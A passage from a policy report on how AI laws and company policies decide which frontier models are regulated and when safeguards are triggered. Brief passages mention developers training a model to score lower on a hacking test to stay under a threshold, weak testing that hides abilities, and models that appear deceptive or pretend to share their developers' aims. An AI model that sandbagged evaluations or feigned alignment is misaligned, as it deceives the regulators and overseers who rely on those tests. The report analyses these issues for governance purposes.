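| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Capability; designation by the Commission | Enforceable |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | None | Starts 1 January 2027 |
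| Illinois Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million | None | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The EU's 10²⁵ threshold is already a poor fit. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* said in July 2025 that they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models. Sexton, citing Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had crossed it by June 2025 and that the number may reach 357 by 2030. Fifteen companies would have to produce an average of about 24 models each to reach 357.

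The experts suggested raising the threshold, letting developers contest their classification quickly, trying measures other than compute, and announcing that enforcement would focus on frontier risks. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to spare their own companies. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

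Covering too many models burdens the regulator as well as developers. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That would mean about ten models per person by 2030. Adopting the American threshold of 10²⁶ would help only for a while, because the number of models above it is expected to grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

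### Counting training compute

The great advantage of compute is that developers know the figure before training starts. Companies must reserve chips well ahead of large training runs, so the EU expects them to foresee crossing the threshold and to notify the Commission within two weeks (PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on early application and tolerably on verification, since outsiders can estimate a training run's compute from its chips and electricity use.

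Whether a compute threshold covers a model can depend on which computation counts. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for initial training and another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ only because the law counts later training as well as the original run. The law does not settle every case. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should count the computation it used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that crashed. A company near the threshold has an incentive to choose the answer that keeps it below, and a regulator would have to audit the company's training records to check.

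Companies that modify someone else's model raise a similar difficulty. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute (Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, but someone could remove the model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that.

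### How better algorithms move the line

Even if everyone counted honestly, a fixed compute threshold would go out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If, for example, the compute needed fell to a third each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three, which is below both the American and European thresholds.

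The threefold rate is an assumption, and the time regulators have depends heavily on it.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after three years | Time until it drops below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 8 × 10²³ | 1.4 years |
| Tenfold | 10²³ | 1 year |

A planner should take the lower rows seriously, because better algorithms may have contributed to the recent sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

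Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. If they grow fivefold a year, a leading developer that uses 10²⁶ FLOP today will use 1.25 × 10²⁸ in three years, and a threshold of 10²⁶ will then cover models trained with less than a hundredth of the leader's computation. The threshold will therefore include many ordinary models while missing others that were trained with less computation but have the capabilities that worried lawmakers. Raising it would reduce the burden on ordinary models but leave more of the dangerous ones uncovered, and lowering it would do the reverse. No single threshold can solve both problems, so lawmakers who want to revise it must first decide which problem matters more.

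### Reasoning, distillation and continual learning

Compute thresholds date from a period when developers made models more capable mostly by scaling up initial training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why this suited regulators. Large training runs needed scarce chips and energy, so regulators could tell who was attempting one, and they could use scaling laws to estimate roughly how capable the resulting model would be.

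Reasoning at run time weakened the link between training computation and capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Article 51 of the EU AI Act counts computation used for training, and Caputo thinks officials would have to interpret that wording very broadly to include thinking time. Counting it would also be awkward because the user often decides how long a model thinks, so the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another.

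Caputo also suspected that developers were running out of ways to improve models through pretraining. OpenAI's recent progress makes that less likely. But the criticism of compute thresholds still holds, because it depends only on reasoning adding ability that the thresholds don't measure.

Distillation lets a developer use a large model's answers to train a smaller one with much less compute. For example, a company could train a large model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and use its answers to train a small one with 8 × 10²⁴. The small model would fall below every threshold in the table of laws, even if it kept most of a dangerous skill. The American texts count changes that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", but a new model trained on another's answers does not clearly qualify. New York's abandoned clause covered distillation directly, but it would have required officials to decide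 how much a model had gained from the one whose answers it was trained on.

Continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning permanently from its use, would create a harder legal problem. When the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could learn continually as people do, though the coding company Cursor was already updating one of its models several times a day. Wilf-Townsend points out that there could eventually be at least as many different models as users. A model might be safe when its developer tests it and then pick up dangerous knowledge during months of work at a pharmaceutical company.

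Neither a compute figure nor an audit from before release would show what a model learns afterward. SB 53 counts modifications "the developer applies", so it might not count learning that a customer causes. If legislators counted all computation after release, nearly every popular model would eventually exceed the threshold, which would then no longer separate dangerous models from heavily used ones.

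Responsibility would also become harder to assign. Suppose a developer takes care to keep its model from discriminating by race, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but probably could not have detected it, and the developer, which had the expertise, no longer controlled the model. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, which would raise privacy problems, or for limits on how developers let their models change.

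### Measuring capability

A definition based on capability is the most direct, because a model's capabilities make it dangerous. It would include o1-mini or a distilled model if they were dangerous, and exclude a model that learned little from a great deal of compute. Sexton argues that as more models cross the compute thresholds, definitions should become dynamic and, ideally, capability-based.

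But nobody can apply such a definition until there is something to test. Before training, a developer can only forecast a model's abilities. During training it can test unfinished versions, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that abilities are hardest to establish at this stage. It can test properly before release, though users may still find abilities that the tests missed. A developer that learns at the end of training that a rule applies has lost the months it needed to prepare.

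Such a rule also gives companies a reason to avoid testing, because a dangerous result brings new duties. Regulators can weaken this incentive by making the tests compulsory, but then they need some other way to decide who must run them. Caputo raises this problem about the EU, asking whether every general-purpose model would need an evaluation and how a small AI Office would cope. The compute figure, officially only a presumption, will probably decide most cases. The Commission's priorities also suggest this. A note from early 2026, summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), put a review of the compute threshold on the year's list and moved the criteria for systemic risk down it.

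Capability tests also go out of date, as the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. A law that set its threshold by a benchmark score could soon cover every new model. A law that named a harmful task, such as breaking into a company's network without help, would last longer but leave more room for argument about whether a model had done it.

### Designating models one by one

Designation lets officials deal with a dangerous model that a general rule does not cover. Under Article 51, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The American state laws have no equivalent. A California official who learned of an alarming model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could not bring it under SB 53.

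Designation by officials gives developers the least warning, since they cannot be sure that a rule applies until officials decide. Officials can designate only models they know about, so the simplest way to avoid designation is to keep a model secret. They would not have known about Gopher for a year, for example. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the EU Act may cover models they never release publicly.

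A power to designate models does not become obsolete as a numerical threshold does, but it needs well-informed staff. Caputo thinks the EU has probably relied on knowing a few leading companies, so that the Commission can decide about each new OpenAI model as it appears. That approach would be harder to sustain if reasoning and distillation allowed many more companies to build dangerous models. Designation also lets officials treat a disfavoured company more harshly than its rivals, so published criteria and a right of appeal are more important than under a simple numerical rule.

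### Regulating developers instead of models

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a law should use spending to determine which companies it covers. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Once a company qualifies, its duties cover all its risky activities.

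Some dangers would not appear in a description of any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or quietly abolish the committee meant to stop reckless releases. It might also own a highly capable agent without knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge, neither of which is very dangerous until someone connects them.

Developer-based rules also remove the need to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and add software to existing models, so a law that requires a report on each new release must specify which of these changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company regularly report any major new capabilities it has found in its models, and report separately when it makes a decision likely to increase capabilities substantially.

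Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI developers with banks and drug makers. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. They supervise banks as whole institutions because a badly run bank can make its products risky overnight. Frontier developers resemble banks because a model's safety depends on constant monitoring and on software that the company can change at any time. Ball and Ramakrishnan also count only five to ten such developers in the United States, and the list changes more slowly than the technology.

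They like rules about the uses of AI even less. They argue that a 2025 Texas bill might have required an employer to do an impact assessment merely to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the ad.

One objection to the $1 billion spending threshold is that a company could avoid it by splitting into subsidiaries that each spend less. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies could be covered that any attempt would be obvious. The state laws guard against similar splitting by adding up revenue across companies under common control.

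A rule based on research spending still needs difficult definitions. The sample text for such a rule covers work on models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a large technology company's lawyers could argue for years about which of its research budgets that includes. Spending is still a better test than revenue for covering newcomers. A start-up that raises $2 billion and trains a powerful model before selling anything has no revenue, so under SB 53 it would have only the basic duties.

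Continual learning could also weaken this approach. Wilf-Townsend observes that if models change substantially after release, supervising how a company develops them will not cover everything that matters.

The most serious objection to a spending test is that it can miss companies that spend little. The test keeps up with the frontier because the leaders spend more every year, but it ignores the fixed level at which capabilities become dangerous. If dangerous capabilities spread to many small developers, the rule will cover only the most advanced developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and answer that the leading companies would still pose special risks and need special supervision. That is true, but it doesn't address the small developers that the rule would miss.

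California's SB 53 uses compute and revenue to decide which companies it covers, then requires the large ones to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, govern themselves and manage internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan described this kind of mixed design as a sensible intermediate step a few months before the state adopted it.

### A secret threshold or a published one

The EU and US states publish their figures, but the federal government uses a classified capability threshold, which it created through an order on reviewing models before release.

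Keeping a rule's criteria secret has advantages when the subject is weapons. A published list of the skills that worry a government could show attackers which ones to look for, and a threshold based on intelligence about foreign attackers might reveal what the government knows. A developer also cannot aim just below a threshold it has not seen. If a published rule covered models that score 80 or more on a test of cyberattack skill, a company whose model scored 82 might weaken it slightly, or train it to do worse on that test, and release it at 79 when it was still almost as dangerous.

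Even if the government keeps a threshold secret, companies can gradually work out where it is from how their models are classified. Suppose a company learns only whether each model scores above or below the threshold. If its models score 50, 75 and then 62, the three results can narrow the threshold's possible range from 100 points to about 12. Companies that share their results will narrow it faster. The government can move the threshold or change the test, but each change makes it harder for honest developers to plan.

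A classified threshold does badly on California's three criteria for a definition. Developers cannot apply it before training, it is simple only for the officials who hold it, and outsiders cannot verify that those officials applied it equally to two rival companies. Outside verification is important after the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when outsiders had to guess at the government's reasons. Allied governments also cannot easily align their rules with a number they have not seen.

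A government can keep most of the benefit of secrecy by hiding only the test questions and the most sensitive details. It could publish which companies must submit models, which kinds of danger it tests for and how a developer can appeal. Independent experts with security clearance could check that officials applied the same standard to everyone.

### Five models under four rules

The invented cases below show what each rule would cover. The last case is the model from the efficiency example, three years later. The spending rule is Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test.

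| Model | EU compute line | State laws | Spending rule | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous flagship, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, from a company with large revenue and spending | Yes | Yes, all duties | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous small model that the same company distilled from it, 8 × 10²⁴ | No | Not as a frontier model | Yes, through the company | Yes |
| Dangerous first model, 3 × 10²⁶, from a start-up that has spent $2 billion and earned nothing | Yes | Basic duties only | Yes | Yes |
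| Harmless office assistant, 2 × 10²⁵, from a company that spent $50 million | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dangerous model of 2029, 3.7 × 10²⁴, from a laboratory that spent $20 million | No | No | No | Yes |

The capability test classifies every model correctly, but only if somebody runs it. A regulator could use spending and compute to decide which developers must report and test before release, use the test results to decide what further duties they have, and keep the power to designate models that the spending and compute figures miss. This would handle the first four models. The office assistant's developer would have to run some tests but would then have no further duties.

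It would probably miss the model of 2029. The laboratory would have no duty to report the model, and officials might not hear of it until anyone could download it, when designation would do little good. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They think strict controls on who may possess such models would endanger personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. They would instead invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by giving its defenders frontier models.

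## Setting safeguards in advance and tying them to triggers

An agency and a developer can agree in advance that if a model reaches a stated capability threshold, then stated safeguards will be in place. Writers on AI policy call this an if-then commitment. Arguing about safeguards only after a model has done something alarming adds weeks or months to the time needed to put them in place.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on if-then commitments in 2023, explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that people can agree to such a commitment without agreeing on a forecast. Those who expect the danger next year will expect to pay for safeguards soon, while those who think it will never come will expect to pay for little more than tests.

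### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could give would-be attackers the expert advice on chemical and biological weapons that most of them lack. He sets the capability threshold, which he calls a "tripwire", at the point where a model's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. He assumes this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Without such details, a threshold like "helps with weapons" might be broad enough to include the information in a chemistry textbook.

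Nobody can run the ideal test, in which novices would try to make a real weapon with and without the model. Researchers can instead give novices laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the model's part over chat to learn where novices need help. The cheapest option is to ask the model questions about biology. A poor score is good evidence that the model cannot replace an expert, but a high score does not show that it can. Testers also have to work hard to get the model's best performance.

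Karnofsky proposes two safeguards for a model that reaches this threshold. The developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even keep such a model, so it would probably have to pause development when warning signs appeared. Safeguards on an open-weight model are easy to remove, so the commitment there might be to keep the weights private. Karnofsky does not settle whether the danger would justify losing the benefits of an open release.

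Someone must also decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Early company policies involved boards of directors in key decisions and promised outside audits, but Karnofsky expected that commitments would eventually need qualified auditors and the force of law. In a follow-up that December, Karnofsky (2024) discussed possible tripwires for other dangers.

A regulator's version might look like this invented example, which supplies the numbers for the calculations below.

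| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat | Criminals use a model to break into hospital networks |
| Capability threshold | A 50% time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks, on software and hacking tasks |
| Test | The agency measures each developer's best model, released or not, every two months |
| Safeguard | Identity checks and monitoring for customers who use the model for security work, which take six months to set up |
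| Decision-maker | The agency's director, whose ruling a developer can appeal only after complying |

### Risk tiers and safety margins in the EU

Developers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must write a safety framework that divides most serious risks into tiers. Under Measure 4.1, the tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. Measure 1.1 requires the developer to describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, so there should always be a plan for the next one. But the description need only be "high-level", so a developer could write a few sentences that would be hard to hold it to later.

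The Code also ties testing to triggers. Under Measure 1.2, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or a decision to give more users access to the model. If one of these evaluations produces a worrying result, the developer broadens its assessment or carries out a full one. Regardless of the results, it must do a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

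To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer must include a safety margin, which is the distance between the point where action starts and the point where harm becomes possible. Measure 4.1 lists what the margin should allow for:

- The model may improve after the assessment.
- The tests may have failed to draw out its full abilities, or similar assessments may have been wrong before.
- Users may get around the safeguards, or the safeguards may stop working.

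Measure 4.2 then allows the developer to continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. If the developer can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going any further. A signatory therefore cannot wait until a model reaches the dangerous tier to start building the safeguard.

The Code requires only an "appropriate" margin and gives no figure. The developer chooses the margin and explains the choice to the AI Office in a report on the model, along with the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies can also decline to sign the Code and show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. Officials who receive these reports need a way to judge whether the margin is large enough.

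### Calculating the trigger

Suppose harm becomes possible at capability level T, capability doubles every d months, and the safeguard has a lead time of L months. While people are setting up the safeguard, capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). For the safeguard to be ready when capability reaches T, they must start when capability is at

**T / 2^(L/d)**

In the example, T is 160 hours and L is six months. If capability doubles every 3.1 months, the fastest recent rate calculated earlier, it grows 3.8-fold in six months, so work must start when the time horizon reaches about 42 hours. If capability doubles every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, work can start as late as about 88 hours.

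Underestimating the growth rate does more harm than overestimating it. If the agency assumes a doubling time of seven months and the actual figure is 3.1, it starts work on the safeguard at 88 hours and has less than three months before models reach 160 hours. The safeguard arrives more than three months late, when the horizon is about 340 hours. If the agency assumes 3.1 months and the actual figure is seven, it starts at 42 hours and the safeguard is ready about seven and a half months early. The developer then pays for identity checks it does not yet need, and some honest security researchers face extra paperwork. Where the harm from a late safeguard would be much worse than that, the agency should assume the faster rate.

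The agency also measures capability only every two months, so a model could pass 42 hours the day after a test and go undetected until the next test. The agency therefore adds two months to the lead time, which lowers the trigger to about 27 hours at the faster rate and about 72 hours at the slower one.

### Measurement error and capability jumps

Test results can be wrong as well as late. If a model's true time horizon might be twice the measured one, the agency has to halve the trigger. It must also allow for a capability jump, which is a rise much larger or earlier than expected from the trend. If the next model might be four times as capable as expected, the agency has to divide the trigger by four. The table shows how these allowances combine, including at the 4.3-month doubling time that METR estimates for the period since 2023.

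| What the agency allows for | Doubling in 3.1 months | 4.3 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month lead time | 42 hours | 61 hours | 88 hours |
| Plus two months between tests | 27 | 44 | 72 |
| Plus a twofold measurement error | 13 | 22 | 36 |
| Plus a fourfold jump | 3.3 | 5.5 | 9 |

METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026, so an agency that wanted every allowance in the table should already have acted, whichever of these growth rates holds. When the lead time is long and progress is fast, the trigger is often so low that models have already passed it, and the agency might as well build the safeguard now.

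A shorter lead time is more useful. If the developer builds and tests the identity checks in advance, so that switching them on takes a month, the trigger with every allowance rises from 3.3 hours to about 10 at the fastest rate. More frequent testing also helps. With no other allowances, weekly automated tests would raise the trigger from 27 hours to about 40, which is a good reason for the light evaluations in the EU Code.

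Some of these triggers are also above the 16 hours that METR's current tasks can reliably measure, so an agency relying on those tasks could not tell whether a model had reached 27 or 42 hours. It would have to commission longer tasks or act at 16 hours. Acting at 16 hours would leave about ten months before models reached 160 hours at the fastest rate, enough for the six-month safeguard and the two-month gap between tests, with about two months to spare.

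The formula also depends on T. If harm becomes possible at 80 hours instead of 160, every figure in the table halves, which is another reason to study where that threshold lies.

### What companies have promised

Developers set their own triggers before governments required any. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

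METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
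| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

All twelve companies explained how they might change their policies, but only eight stated when they would stop developing a model. Five policies lacked a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities. Without that commitment, a company can stay below its own threshold by testing badly. These counts show only which promises a policy includes, and companies can make the same promise with very different margins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that policies differ in how much room they leave between a test result and a threshold, and in whether the final safeguard is to pause development or delete the model's weights.

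OpenAI's policy ties thresholds to stages of development. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The "Critical" level therefore covers internal use, which many rules do not.

Companies also measure danger from different baselines. For its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines like these keep companies from comparing each new model only with the best one already on sale, which could make every release look like a small step while the total danger grew.

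The differences are greatest for cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds of the three leading companies. OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish. Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm a model would be expected to cause, so a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no cyber threshold. It had earlier listed cyberattacks as a danger whose threshold was still unclear, and it dropped the category in February 2026. Months later, in one of its most visible acts of caution, Anthropic restricted one of its models to chosen organisations because of the model's hacking skill, even though its policy had no trigger for that danger.

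Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, with a shared way of measuring it, that any company could exceed. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then compare the totals with and without AI. They adjust the result for how the developer releases the model.

In a hypothetical example, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $100 million. Releasing a model to the public raises this to 15,000 attempts and a 2% success rate, or $300 million, which is $200 million of added harm. Limiting access to vetted customers would cut the added harm to a tenth, or $20 million, while publishing the weights would double it to $400 million. If the threshold for added harm is $100 million for every type of release, the developer could release the model to vetted customers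 but would need stronger safeguards before offering it to everyone.

This approach makes developers and regulators state their assumptions, but the numbers are still weak. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative, and the evidence is weakest on how much each form of release changes the harm, which decides the outcome in the example. Even the present cost of cybercrime is uncertain, with one estimate ranging from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any number. They had more success with AI that automates AI research, where they propose watching for a clear break in the rate of progress. All three companies' thresholds for that danger could fit under such a rule.

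### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original version committed the company to pause development or release if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led the revision.

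The policy worked at least once. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on the safeguards even though it could not tell whether its models had passed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. These safeguards included automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop them and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies within months.

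Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. By 2026 its models passed most quick biology tests. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available before such studies finish. The lead time in the formula therefore includes the time needed to interpret a test.

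Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the safeguards planned for later levels included some that no company could implement alone. According to a RAND report that the company cites, nobody can currently protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against theft by foreign states is now only a recommendation. The company added a public list of safety goals, which it calls a roadmap, and regular reports on the overall risk from its models. It kept the safeguards already in place.

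In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund worry most about the loss of the commitment to pause. They argue that a company that stopped work would send a strong signal that the danger was real, which might prompt governments to act. A report that admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them.

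Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the revision more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old promise had an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency but later applied whenever a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The prospect of a costly pause also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. They preferred an honest policy to a strict one that the company would not follow. In his personal defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky acknowledges that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself firmly, although it had always been able to revise the policy.

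The argument for honesty is sound, but if the lead writer of the most influential voluntary policy concluded that one company could not keep its strictest promises while rivals made none, governments should not count on such promises for the most dangerous models. They can still learn from the parts that worked. Anthropic's weaker but more specific goals have produced at least one result. The company planned to develop, by January 2027, an internal method of breaking its own safeguards that would match or beat all the outsiders it pays to try. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached that goal in October 2026, though this is the company's own assessment.

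The revision also removed an early warning. Previously, the next threshold for automated AI research was a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. If a model had reached it, the company would have had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a single, much higher one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still in force in December, acknowledges that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

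### Meeting a threshold in advance

Under version 3.4, one way to reach the AI research threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the previous rate, plausibly because AI has automated much of the research. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain each year, the doubled rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

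On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three days later, METR published its finding that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. On 10 November, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a safety document dated 9 November had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the safety document concerned a single model, while the later report concerned the direction of the company's research.

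A trigger based on expected progress follows the formula's recommendation by starting the work before the danger arrives. But outsiders can check a test score more easily than an expectation, especially when much of the evidence is secret, and an optimistic company could use the same wording to declare that it expected no such acceleration. A regulator could require action as soon as either a developer's forecast or an independent measurement reaches the trigger.

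Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan for that point consists of ambitious security projects, comprehensive records of its AI development, checks on how its models behave, better attempts to break its own safeguards, and risk reports reviewed by an outsider. The company rightly finished the work on breaking its safeguards a month before it announced that it had met the threshold.

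Anthropic slowed down anyway on 30 November, postponing training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's alignment with human intentions (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei attributed the delay to a wish for a higher standard of safety, not to any particular incident. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The two measures protect different people, because only the training delay limits what the company's own staff can use. Six weeks is less than a quarter of the lead time in the earlier example, so a delay of that length is useful mainly for finishing safeguards that are already well advanced.

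The company's delay was voluntary. In the essay announcing it, Amodei called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, its chief executive was asking for a version that would bind all developers. This is consistent with the company's view that one developer cannot bear the burden alone, and it partly meets Williams and Freund's call for stronger support for regulation.

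### When people dispute the result

A general objection to triggers is that people agree on a threshold while it is far away and argue about it once a model gets close. Anthropic's difficulty with biology tests supports this. Mengesha and colleagues compare the problem with climate negotiations, where disagreement about where a threshold lies can block joint action. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as a model appearing deceptive or pretending to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this, or nearly, and no developer paused as a result.

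This is a fair warning about how easily people get used to behaviour that once alarmed them. But the imagined trigger had no test for what counts as deception and no particular safeguard attached, and by the post's own account, nobody knows which safeguards would be appropriate. With those gaps, the trigger would probably have failed even if everyone had taken it seriously.

Even a good test will leave some cases in doubt, so the rule has to specify how to handle them. Suppose the trigger is 42 hours and the true horizon may be anywhere from half to twice the measured one. If the agency must prove that a model has reached the trigger, it has to wait until the model measures 84 hours. If the developer must prove that the model has *not* reached it, action starts at 21 hours. The horizon doubles twice between those two figures, which takes about six months at the fastest rate, so the choice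 of who must prove the case can use up the safeguard's entire lead time.

Placing the burden of proof on the developer does more harm when the alarm is false, so it suits safeguards that are inexpensive or easy to reverse. Anthropic did roughly this in 2025 when it switched on its filters without being sure it needed them. A regulator might reasonably demand stronger evidence before requiring a long pause in development, and use the less expensive safeguards while collecting that evidence.

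### When companies rewrite the promise

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A company should update its policy when it learns something new about testing, but it can also use the same procedure to move the threshold when it is about to miss a deadline.

Legal duties make it harder for a developer to raise a threshold so that a new model avoids safeguards. California requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. Under the EU Code, a developer must record how and why it changed its framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. Neither requirement prevents a developer from raising a threshold, but the EU's lets officials see the change and question it. A regulator could also rule that a raised threshold will not apply to any model already in training. The developer could then still correct a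 bad threshold for later models, but the change would not help it release the current one.

A common legal minimum would also give companies less reason to rewrite their triggers. Anterola and colleagues note that if one company adopts weaker triggers, the others come under pressure to match it. But Karnofsky admitted in 2024 that even regulation may be too hard to enforce everywhere, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage to reckless ones. This problem grows as dangerous abilities become cheaper and more developers can build them.

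### Triggers for the state

A developer's commitment covers only its own actions. If a model helps criminals attack hospitals despite the filters, the company cannot repair the hospitals' computers. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to decide their own part of the response well before a model crosses a threshold.

The same trigger formula works for governments, but it gives a lower trigger because public bodies are slower. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to replace their most vulnerable systems, and harm still becomes possible at a time horizon of 160 hours. At the fastest growth rate, the government must start the replacement when the time horizon reaches about 11 hours, or earlier to allow for late or inaccurate tests. The developer's six-month safeguard would not have to start until 42 hours. If METR's software tasks are a fair guide to hacking skill, models had passed the government's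 trigger by February 2026, while the developer still had several months before it had to start.

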